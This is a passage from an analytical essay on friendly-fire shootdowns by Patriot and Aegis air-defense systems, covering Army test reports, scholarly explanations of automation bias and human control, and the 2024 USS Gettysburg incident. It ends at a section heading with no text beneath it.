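In *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, its assessment for fiscal year 2007, DOT&E reported that Patriot's ability to work with other air-defense systems had improved markedly since 2002, although some problems remained. The improvement mattered because the Defense Science Board had criticized the lack of shared information among those systems. Patriot met its requirements against some ballistic missiles but not others, and its performance against aircraft and cruise missiles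 was mixed. DOT&E did not mention the simulated fratricides.

DOT&E reported that PDB-6 had increased the workload of some operators, and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army Evaluation Center reached a similar conclusion, from which Hawley inferred more strongly that, with unchanged training, Patriot had become too complex for its operators to use effectively. DOT&E's finding was significantly narrower, since it covered only some operators and some operations. But DOT&E did not list those operations, and the limit is not very reassuring if they included telling a friendly aircraft from a missile.

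### The request to release the software

The Army could still field PDB-6 through a conditional materiel release, which lets units receive a system that still has known problems. Hawley described "enormous pressure" on his team to support one, with the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. He wrote that the request contained "the usual 'all is well with the system' comments" and mostly ignored the failures of performance and training.

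There was a reasonable case for releasing the software anyway. Holding PDB-6 back would have left Patriot units with older software until the Army reformed its training, which was a risk if the new software was somewhat better. That argument supports releasing PDB-6 only with a plain warning about its operators.

Hawley attributes the omission partly to how the Army handled test results. When a test exposed a fault in the equipment, the program manager had to submit a "get well" plan, and the evaluators monitored his progress. Other commands were responsible for correcting faults in training. The evaluators could inform those commands but could not require a plan or even a reply. The Army also classed soldiers' performance as a matter of system support rather than system performance, which made it easy to treat as secondary.

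This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Patriot radar's poor reliability was an equipment problem with the formal process and a "get well" plan behind it, yet it was also hard to fix. In early PDB-6 testing, a battery averaged 7.8 hours between critical failures, well short of the required 21, and the radar was the main cause. Reliability was good in the field phase of the later test, but the radar again kept Patriot below its reliability requirement in tests that ended in 2013.

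### What changed in training

Hawley reported some progress by 2007. The Air Defense Artillery School had begun to develop better training that replaced some of the drills with deliberate practice and active thinking. The laboratory had also tested a reconfigurable simulator with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit with which Riggs had watched false missile tracks in Kuwait. Hawley called this demonstration a "tentative first step".

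Ten years later, Hawley gave a fuller account. He thought perhaps the most important change was that the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right. The Army had changed the chain of command for firing to add more oversight. Instructors used incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught soldiers how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot's shots, under restrictions similar to those it had imposed during the war.

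These changes directly address what happened in 2003. They also seem closer to the training that helped in Skitka's second experiment, which explained the likely errors, than to simply telling participants to check the aid, which made no significant difference.

Hawley remained dissatisfied because the Army had mostly added new lessons to old courses without making the courses much longer. It had not adopted the new training approaches specialists recommended, and it still moved soldiers out of air-battle jobs before they became truly proficient. He wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script and the operators faced something they hadn't trained for.

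As with PDB-6, he gave no numbers. But the pattern he described suggests that the new lessons may have taught soldiers to recognize the particular errors of 2003 without making them much better at recognizing unfamiliar ones.

### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The Defense Science Board had wanted Mode 4 repaired. US forces eventually replaced it with Mode 5, which uses stronger encryption and can transmit an aircraft's position as well as its identity.

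Better IFF should mean that fewer friendly aircraft appear unidentified, so crews have to make a judgment less often. But a transponder without power, which was probably the fault in the Tornado, cannot reply in any mode. And if a crew believes it is looking at a ballistic missile, Mode 5 is no more help than Mode 4 was.

### Later tests of Patriot

After the PDB-6 test, the Army bought a second simulator so it could present simulated targets and live aircraft to two batteries at once. DOT&E recorded that the Army tested the next release, PDB-6.5, in fiscal year 2010. The Army then tested PDB-7 from May 2012 to January 2013.

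After the PDB-7 test, DOT&E wrote that Patriot training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", and that the same had been true in the two previous tests. This is the best independent support for Hawley's view, because DOT&E judged the whole system and had no stake in his theory of automation. The finding is also broader than his, since a complex engagement could mean a raid of several missiles, and a crew might fail by missing an enemy as well as by shooting at a friend.

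| System | Operational test | What DOT&E reported about operators |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to February 2007 | Some operations required more expertise than the training standard provided |
| PDB-6.5 | Fiscal year 2010 | Training inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training still inadequate, and proficiency varied widely |
| IBCS | August 2021 to October 2022 | Assessed, but the findings are secret |

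The crews in the PDB-7 test may have been weaker than those in the field, because the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. DOT&E asked the Army to choose units with a representative range of skill for future tests. But Hawley had complained that the Army routinely moved people on just as they became useful, so the test may have accidentally reproduced a real weakness.

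The Army also wrote the tactics for PDB-7 without first examining its operating procedures thoroughly, so the procedures that crews learned and followed against some threats made Patriot perform worse.

Some gaps in the testing lasted for years. In 2005, DOT&E recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the setting most likely to reveal how crews treat friendly ones. In 2013 it was still recommending this, and still asking for a firing against an anti-radiation missile and for target launches at times the crews did not know in advance. Unannounced launches are relevant to General Vane's question about vigilance, because a crew that knows when the target is coming doesn't have to stay vigilant.

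By 2013 the Army had dealt with 14 of the 21 recommendations then open, according to DOT&E, but "Improve Patriot training" was among the seven that remained. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* for fiscal year 2015 listed inadequate training among the PDB-7 problems that could harm the next release, PDB-8, if the Army did not correct them. A later DOT&E report repeated the general warning about uncorrected PDB-7 problems.

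### IBCS

The Army's current solution to the isolation of Patriot batteries is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), made by Northrop Grumman. It links Patriot's radars and launchers, smaller Sentinel surveillance radars, and command posts called engagement operations centers in one network. Soldiers in a center can monitor the air picture and direct engagements using equipment located elsewhere. In 2007, Hawley listed a future system of this kind and the Fire Coordination Center among the changes that might give people more effective control.

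IBCS could help with a false track if a second radar covers the same piece of sky. Interference that causes a false track on one radar may not cause one on a different type of radar in a different place. But the operators or the software have to treat the lack of a detection by the second radar as evidence against the track.

The Army ran the main operational test of IBCS between August 2021 and October 2022, with simulated battles, a sustained period of live air operations and three missile firings. DOT&E considered the test adequate in its fiscal year 2023 report, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. It said it had assessed how well soldiers could operate the system and whether their training was sufficient, but it put the findings in a secret report. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in April 2023, and a test battalion in the United States received IBCS under a conditional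 release, the same kind of permission the Army had sought for PDB-6.

The Army's way of developing IBCS partly answers Hawley's complaint that the Pentagon fixed a system's requirements at the start and left most of the serious testing until it was too late to redesign anything. The Army updates IBCS software in shorter cycles and submits a new test plan each year, which at least gives it repeated chances to act on what crews find difficult. In its report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E said its evaluation had not changed and the Army still had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies from the main test. A follow-on test was planned to check those corrections.

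That test ended on 2 October 2025. According to the U.S. Army, soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery, tracked two maneuvering cruise missiles, identified them as hostile and destroyed each with the first interceptor. The developers base their case largely on results like this. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025), which carried Northrop Grumman's account of a firing that August, reported 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015.

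The 32 successes in a row show that IBCS can direct an interceptor to a target, although they would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 percent if the trials were independent and equally difficult. The tests provide little evidence about fratricide, because a missile test gives the crew a real target to shoot at and the score does not count friendly aircraft that the crew correctly left alone. The live air operations in the main test could have provided such evidence, but DOT&E kept the results secret.

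The Army also plans to pair IBCS with a new radar that covers all directions instead of one sector. After tests in 2024, DOT&E judged the radar "not currently suitable" in *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and move. DOT&E had too little data to assess how well the radar would perform against ballistic missiles or whether it would survive an attack by anti-radiation missiles. The Army intends to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal year 2027.

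In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote that hardware and software alone cannot accomplish missions. He wanted testers to measure a system's usability and the workload, fatigue and frustration it causes, and said that surveys were often the only way to measure them. Hawley had asked for more than surveys after the PDB-6 test, where testers had wanted to rely mostly on questionnaires to judge the operators' effect on the system. He wrote that operators who don't fully understand new software "don't know what they don't know". A soldier can report that a display tired or confused him, but one who shot down a friendly aircraft believing it was a missile may report that everything went well.

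## Studies that compare the Army's and the Navy's practice

Operational tests showed how well Army crews handled Patriot, but not whether another service would have done better with a similar system. The Navy is the obvious comparison because Aegis offers much the same choice between manual and automatic operation. Researchers who have studied both systems disagree about what went wrong. Some attribute the failures to each service's rules and habits, one to the way the Pentagon buys software, and others to automation itself.

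In 1988 the Aegis crew misread correct data from their system, whereas in 2003 the Patriot crews accepted their system's wrong classification. Any explanation that covers both services has to account for this difference.

### Doctrine, training and certification

In their 2024 comparison of Aegis and Patriot, Kahn and colleagues argue that an organization can create automation bias in its crews. The two systems are very similar, so any differences in how the Navy and Army use them probably come from doctrine, training and certification.

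Kahn and colleagues think the Army was biased toward trusting Patriot. They cite the 2002 manual that made automatic engagement the default, the rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. They think this habit extended to semi-automatic mode, because in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in that mode and a person confirmed the engagement.

They think the Navy had a bias toward the human. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify each track, and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. The 1991 Navy training manual warned crews about faulty IFF equipment and told them their training was "a never-ending process".

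The evidence for the two services differs in kind. Much of what Kahn and colleagues report about the Army comes from people who investigated its failures, while their evidence about the Navy includes what the Navy told its own trainees. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show how the Navy had trained that crew, though it may show what the Navy had learned by then. Even a sailor who distrusted the equipment and followed the manual's advice on silent contacts could shoot down the wrong aircraft.

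Kahn and colleagues also say little about how either service certified its crews. Their main conclusion, which is more modest and easier to defend, is that neither a bias toward the machine nor a bias toward the human protects a service from accidents.

### The captain's rules and the designers' rules

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) draws a similar contrast, based partly on a visit to the Navy's Aegis simulation center. His guide, Captain Galluch, had 18 years' experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage.

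Galluch explained that a ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors start writing the rules for its automation months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. The rules can let the computer fire at cruise missiles but leave firing at aircraft to a person. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything in the area would set them off. Patriot crews in 2003 had only a handful of modes, whose rules other people had written years earlier. Scharre concludes that the automation in Aegis carries out the captain's intentions, while Patriot's carried out those of its designers and testers.

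This difference is relevant to the loss of the Tornado because a crew that wrote its own rules for Iraq would have had the chance to narrow Patriot's broad criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile.

Galluch's team showed Scharre some simulated engagements. Firing manually took them well under a minute. In the fully automatic setting, the missile launched within a few seconds, but an officer first had to turn a key to enable the weapons. He turned it back after each launch. Scharre took this as a sign that the sailors respected the automation but did not trust it.

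The Army's use of launchers on standby in 2003 was very similar to Galluch's arrangement, since in both, one human action releases a system that is ready to fire by itself. But Galluch's officer knew what his key would do, while according to Hawley, the Army's tactical director did not realize the effect of his order.

Scharre also notes that only a ship's captain, or someone he authorizes in writing, can activate the Aegis rules, whereas a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews benefit from using their system constantly at sea, while deployed Patriot crews mostly watch their screens. He added that the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, which gives them a reason not to make the training too hard. Hawley thought the Army was "too sloppy an organization" for the rigor that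 Patriot requires. He worked for the Army, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the Navy, but he knew the Navy less well.

The main weakness of Scharre's comparison is that it compares the Navy of Galluch's time, long after the Navy's accident, with the Army at the time of its own accident. In 1988 the Navy already reserved the decision to fire for senior people, and one of them made the wrong decision. The demonstration was also a calm exercise in front of a visitor.

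Scharre supports his case with the Navy's record of nearly 30 years without a similar incident, a record that ended in 2024 when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft. Even before then it was hard to interpret, because he does not say how often Aegis crews had fired. Suppose they were as likely to hit a friendly target as Patriot crews were in 2003, two times in eleven. The chance of no such error in *n* independent engagements would be

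(9 ÷ 11)^*n*,

which stays above 5 percent until *n* reaches 15. The quiet years count for something, since Aegis crews must have tracked a great many airliners and left them alone. But Patriot also came through the 1991 war without shooting down a friendly aircraft, and 12 years later it shot down two.

### The way the Pentagon buys software

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks explanations like these start too late, because a contractor has already designed the software by the time a service trains a crew. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues against two older theories that scholars often apply to military accidents.

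Normal accidents theorists call a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that nobody foresees, and tightly coupled if a small fault can grow into a disaster before anyone can stop it. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to consult, while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot, who understand what is happening. Since an organization can't fully meet both needs, they expect accidents sooner or later, however careful everyone is.

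High reliability theorists are more optimistic. They study organizations that have run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as the Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. They attribute this success to habits such as deferring to experienced people, learning from failures, and letting authority move between the center and the front line. Scharre's account of the Aegis community belongs to this tradition.

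Ding criticizes both groups for concentrating on what happens after a service receives a system. American military software has usually been developed through a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and users try it near the end, when major changes cost too much. Ding thinks this leads to confusing displays, because the designers do not know what operators need. The process also hides faults that appear only when people use the system in ways the designers did not expect, and testers may find hazards too late to fix them.

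One of Ding's examples is Patriot's failure to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a patch, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. He thinks neither older theory explains this well, because specialists understood the fault and better discipline in the Army would not have removed it.

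Ding relies heavily on Matt Jaffe for the Vincennes case. Jaffe had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis during the Vietnam War, and in the mid-1970s he was an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and recalled that he "wound up literally screaming" at his boss about it. Without that indicator, operators had to compare altitudes from different times, either in their heads or on paper. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in only one meeting, which lasted a few hours.

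About 20 years later, Navy researchers in the TADMUS program added an arrow to their prototype display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that Jaffe had a point. But his story only partly supports Ding. Jaffe knew what operators needed and said so, but his employer overruled him, so consulting users earlier helps only if someone with authority listens to them.

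One of Ding's sources, a report by the General Accounting Office (Congress's audit agency), is less affected by hindsight. It appeared three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, so the shootdown could not have influenced what people told them. They found many limitations in the testing of Aegis. On the test ranges, crews could often work out when a simulated attack would come and from which direction. This shows that the Navy had not tested Aegis crews realistically, though Ding doesn't use the report as evidence about the altitude display.

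Ding's best evidence on Patriot is that testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training. The failure to correct it supports his theory, but the failure to train operators on it supports his rivals. Under his own strict standard, a known fault is strong evidence for his theory only if more training could not have dealt with it, and warning crews about this one would have required no new software. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. That is plausible if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had ten seconds, but less so if they had a minute.

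Ding's treatment of IFF is weaker. He attributes IFF's poor performance to how Raytheon and the Army developed Patriot. But the Defense Science Board was criticizing Mode 4, which also depends on the transponders in other services' and countries' aircraft, and the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. Involving Patriot crews earlier in designing their software would not have fixed IFF.

Ding may concede too much to normal accidents theory on the F/A-18. He accepts that the theory fits false tracks caused by nearby radars, because developers could hardly have predicted them. But if Riggs is right, people knew about false missile tracks before the invasion and had not fixed the problem, which is what Ding's own theory predicts.

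The waterfall process was also so common that it can't explain why one service or crew did better than another. Ding contrasts it with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the Air Force planned flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. Kessel Run worked closely with users and made several repairs within 12 hours when the tool faltered. This shows the value of quick feedback, but scheduling transport flights doesn't require telling an airliner from a fighter.

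### A human role in name only

Bode and Watts doubt that better crews would be enough. They cataloged 28 air-defense systems and examined accidents involving four. Besides Aegis and Patriot, these were the Buk, which shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor, which shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate properly, and each upgrade has automated more of their work, leaving them a job that is both minimal and impossibly difficult. Bode and Watts think governments have come to treat this as normal without ever openly deciding that it was acceptable.

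They cite a 1987 US law as an example of how little a formal requirement may achieve. The law allows systems such as Patriot to use lethal fire only after an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined that phrase. They quote Hawley, who thought that "a warm body" at the control station was enough to comply.

If Hawley's account is right, the loss of the F/A-18 fits their argument well, because a human order set off the launch although nobody decided to fire. The loss of the Tornado fits it only partly, because the Patriot crew did decide to fire, though with very little information beyond what the system gave them.

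The Vincennes case fits this argument poorly because the captain had real control over the weapon. He held his fire at first, then turned the key himself, and he used that control wrongly. Bode and Watts attribute the error to the crew's poor grasp of the situation and the difficulty of working with such a complex system. They may be right, but a person can misunderstand a situation and still have the decisive role in it.

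Their practical conditions for meaningful control are better supported than the broad thesis. The conditions are that operators know how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's output. At least one of these conditions was missing in each of the three shootdowns.

Showing that human control has steadily declined would require evidence of how crews use their systems as well as what the systems can do. After 2003, human control over Patriot increased in one respect, because the Air Force kept its authority over each shot and the Army added oversight. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but regard them as tactical adjustments.

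In *Autonomous weapons operational risk*, a 2016 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre had asked the narrower question of what makes human control effective. He set aside what makes it "meaningful", which involves legal and moral responsibility. The two questions need separating because clear responsibility does not guarantee effective control. Everyone aboard the Vincennes knew whose decision it was to fire, and the ship still shot down the airliner.

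### Whether the crews trusted the machine too much

Lewis (2019), in *AI Safety*, writes that the military needs "Goldilocks" trust in its machines, neither too much nor too little. He gives the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 as a case of too much trust, but describes the Vincennes crew as having misread the altitude and IFF information. Others have called the Vincennes case "under-trust", and Scharre places it at the opposite end of the scale from the Patriot shootdowns.

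| Shootdown | What the system showed | What the crew did | Would more trust in the system have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | Correct altitude and civil IFF code, but no aircraft type | Reported a descent and a military IFF code | Partly |
| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile that was really an aircraft | Accepted the classification and fired | No |
| F/A-18 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Accepted the track and readied the launchers | No |

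The 1988 shootdown clearly wasn't a case of "too much trust" in the machine. "Too little trust" is also inaccurate, because it implies that someone saw the correct altitude and rejected it, and there is no good evidence that anyone did. The officer who coordinated air defense may have trusted his sailors' reports too much.

Scharre thinks more automation might have saved Flight 655, since well-written rules should not have fired at an aircraft that was following a commercial route and sending a civil code. The identification rule in force that morning gives him some support, because the airliner never came close to meeting its conditions for an assumed enemy. But everything depends on the rules being well written. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft within 20 miles would have killed the passengers sooner than Captain Rogers did, and Patriot's loosely written criteria did catch a Tornado.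 (Scharre also writes that an Iranian F-14 took off from the same airport at about the same time, which would make the crew's confusion easier to understand. Neither Ding nor Bode and Watts mention it.)

Dotterway's theory that track numbers were swapped also complicates the contrast. As Ding describes it, Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with one entered by another ship, USS Sides, and then reused 4474 for the Navy aircraft. Ding thinks the system should at least have alerted the crew to the change.

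If that happened, the Vincennes crew made a mistake rather like the tactical director's in 2003. Both errors came from not knowing what the system would do by itself, and telling the crews to trust it more or less would not have corrected either. Excessive trust best describes the Tornado shootdown, though even there the crew had few ways to check the information Patriot gave them.

### What two or four cases can establish

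A comparison of the two services can't isolate one cause, because they differ in so many ways. An Aegis crew works together on one ship under one captain, whereas Patriot soldiers work in small groups spread out on land. The two services were also fighting different enemies, 15 years apart. Both shot down aircraft by mistake, so the comparison doesn't include a service that avoided the error.

A single case can still disprove a general claim, and the Vincennes shows that giving the decision to a senior officer does not guarantee a good one. But studying only accidents cannot show how often the same doctrine, software or level of automation did no harm. Ding deserves some credit for deliberately choosing accidents that other scholars use to support the rival theories, which made his test harder to pass.

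The evidence on Patriot is also narrower than it looks from the number of studies, because Kahn and colleagues, Scharre, Ding, and Bode and Watts all rely heavily on Hawley. Hawley's 2017 report attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures", and each study emphasizes the failures that suit its argument.

Comparing crews within one service avoids some of these problems. Bode and Watts report that USS Sides, a frigate without Aegis, received the same radar data as the Vincennes over a data link. Its captain did not fire, because the airliner had not behaved like a combat aircraft. His specialists recognized its civil transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. Both ships were in the Navy, so differences between the services can't explain why their captains judged the airliner differently. But the captains' situations also differed,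 because the airliner was flying toward the Vincennes, which was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

If Riggs's sources are right, the Army's Echo and Alpha Batteries were a similar pair on the night the Army shot down the F/A-18, because Echo fired and Alpha did not. In both pairs, the crew under less immediate threat made the better decision.

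## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, but no one died. The cruiser belonged to the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had come to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking merchant ships for about a year. The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. The unredacted parts are enough to check whether the problems of 1988 and 2003 remained.

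### What happened that night

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

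Late in the evening the defending jets began returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the team in the combat information center mistook them for cruise missiles.

At 11:25 p.m. the cruiser launched an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at the first jet, which was serving as a tanker. Its two aviators watched the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled them from the water.

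About a minute later, the cruiser fired at the second jet, which had recently refueled from the first. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit the afterburners while he and his weapons officer considered ejecting. After its motor burned out, the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. They landed safely. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

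Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile deactivated. The aviators said only that it ran out of fuel and failed to catch them. If the Associated Press is right, somebody on the cruiser recognized the mistake within seconds and aborted the shot, as the Army's board thought the Patriot tactical director should have done in 2003. If the aviators instead outran the missile, nobody on the ship corrected the mistake in time.

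### The equipment, and who knew it was failing

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, blames a lack of joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It doesn't mention equipment, which the investigators' report discusses at length.

Several tools that should have identified the jets were unreliable that night:

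- The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently. Sometimes it showed old data, and sometimes it did not display Mode 5 replies.
- Link 16, a data network through which aircraft automatically report their position and identity, had been dropping out for weeks. It was down for about three hours that evening.
- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
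- The E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft that was watching the same airspace, had radar trouble.

The investigators listed the IFF and Link 16 faults among the causes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, but also says that the IFF malfunction helped make the jets appear as unknown contacts.

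A faulty IFF system is especially dangerous when the crew thinks it works. Suppose a friendly aircraft's reply gets through with probability *r*, and a missile never replies. Silence then multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by

1 ÷ (1 − *r*).

If a crew starts with even odds that it is facing a missile and 95 percent of replies get through, silence multiplies those odds by 20, and the crew should become about 95 percent sure. If only half get through, silence doubles the odds, and the crew should be 67 percent sure. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will therefore treat silence as stronger evidence than it is. These rates are illustrative, as the Navy has not published the real ones.

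Many people knew about the faults before the shootdown. Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, wrote that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units early in the deployment. Several of the ship's watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed often. According to Air Force Times, the strike group had left the IFF problems essentially unaddressed. But the sailors on watch during the shootdown, who had just taken over from the previous shift, did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The investigators wrote that the captain could have understood and mitigated the faults, which does not mean that he knew about them that night.

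Months before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, made a more serious allegation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His sources told him that the Gettysburg's software sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 identity messages and electronic warfare reports, and that the Navy had rushed the software to the ship without disclosing these faults. Eyer wrote that Aegis automatically queries a target before every shot and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. That safeguard depends on the reply reaching the part of the system that controls the weapon.

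By Eyer's account, one operator got a valid reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer also says that a separate network for sharing radar data between ships, which could have identified the jet independently, was down and that the ship had not reported the outage.

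Eyer relied on unnamed sources and openly worried that the Navy would make the captain a scapegoat. The investigators later confirmed much of what he wrote about IFF and Link 16, but the published findings don't confirm that Navy engineers knew of the software faults and withheld that knowledge from the ship. A Navy official said the service "discovered" that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, but didn't say when engineers had first seen it.

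### The captain and his crew

Investigators blamed the captain most. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs, kept quiet about their concerns, and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

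The Navy expects a subordinate who sees a superior making a mistake to say so firmly and keep saying it until someone responds, which it calls "forceful backup". According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but didn't provide that backup. The operator in Eyer's account who pressed a button is a good example, if the story is true. So is a woman on the carrier who, he wrote, announced on the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly but did not insist.

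The captain's decision may not have been as bad as the investigators thought. As with the Patriot crews, a captain who wants only to minimize deaths may be right to fire on a contact that is probably friendly. If a cruise missile would kill a tenth of a crew of about 350 and a mistaken shot would kill two aviators, the threshold for firing is again about a 5 percent chance that the contact is a missile, so being unsure of the target doesn't by itself make the shot unreasonable. The stronger criticism is that he could have checked a little longer before deciding, and the investigators thought he had time to. They did not publish how many seconds he had, or what the ship would have risked by waiting.

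They also measured his decision against the "totality of information" available to him. This standard is demanding because information can be available on a ship without reaching the captain. Other people knew some of it, and Eyer says some was stuck in the software. Hawley's charge of hindsight bias, made in defense of the Patriot tactical director, applies here in a milder form. But a cruiser captain is much more responsible for how information reaches him than a Patriot officer whose equipment and training came from the Army.

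Investigators thought that physiological and psychological factors might have reduced the crew's ability to understand the situation, and Business Insider mentions fatigue. The public version of the report does not estimate how much these factors mattered.

### The strike group

The Gettysburg was responsible for coordinating the strike group's air defense, but it had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, the Navy cut the group's planned exercise from ten days to two because it was short of supply tankers on the East Coast. A strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

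The cruiser's officers also took no part in planning the strikes of 21 December. Members of the watch team did not understand when the strikes would take place, how the aircraft would return or how the Houthis might respond. Planners had written an air-defense briefing for the air wing, but the commander responsible for air and missile defense had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit involved. The later decision to reassign the strike jets added to the confusion. A crew with an accurate list of the aircraft still in the air might have noticed that two had not yet landed on the carrier, whatever its IFF showed.

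The carrier's staff could have overruled the cruiser. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the cruiser had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer monitoring the battle for the admiral did not order a cease-fire.

Investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He had about a minute between the two launches. That was longer than the Patriot tactical director had to abort his missiles in 2003, but it was not long for an officer who first had to learn that the target was friendly. Most of the five minutes came after the second launch, so the delay does not explain either shot, but it did leave the cruiser free to fire a third time.

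### What the Navy did next

Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ wrote that the Navy relieved him, a word that in naval usage can mean a dismissal or an ordinary handover. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents it as a handover, and The Washington Times wrote that he had completed a standard two-year tour. Eyer thought the Navy had not fired Hodges but that his career was over.

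The Navy said it had taken action against everyone responsible, but redacted their names and any punishments. In the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior official said that the action could range from suspending a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law, and that he felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world". Some of the aviators had already concluded that nobody was being held to account. Investigators found that this belief had contributed to leaks on social media.

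Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk posed by the strike group's equipment problems and lack of proficiency.

Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis. The IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and one official said the Navy had worked with its contractors to fix the software. He added that the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the remaining faults, so the work was apparently unfinished a year later.

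The Navy started 15 training initiatives under the center that develops its tactics for surface ships. It also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to feed lessons from accidents into future training, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units. The Navy has not said what the initiatives contain or how it will measure whether they work. The number of initiatives is not much evidence of improvement, because the Army added new lessons after 2003 and testers kept finding its training inadequate.

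The published accounts mention no restriction on the cruiser or on any function of Aegis. A U.S. Navy statement after another accident on 28 April 2025 listed the Gettysburg as part of the strike group, and the Navy's *USS Gettysburg Returns to Naval Station Norfolk from U.S. Southern Command Missions* records a later deployment. The redactions could conceal a temporary restriction, but no publicly known measure resembles the Air Force's 2003 decision to require its approval for each Patriot shot.

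### How it compares with 1988 and 2003

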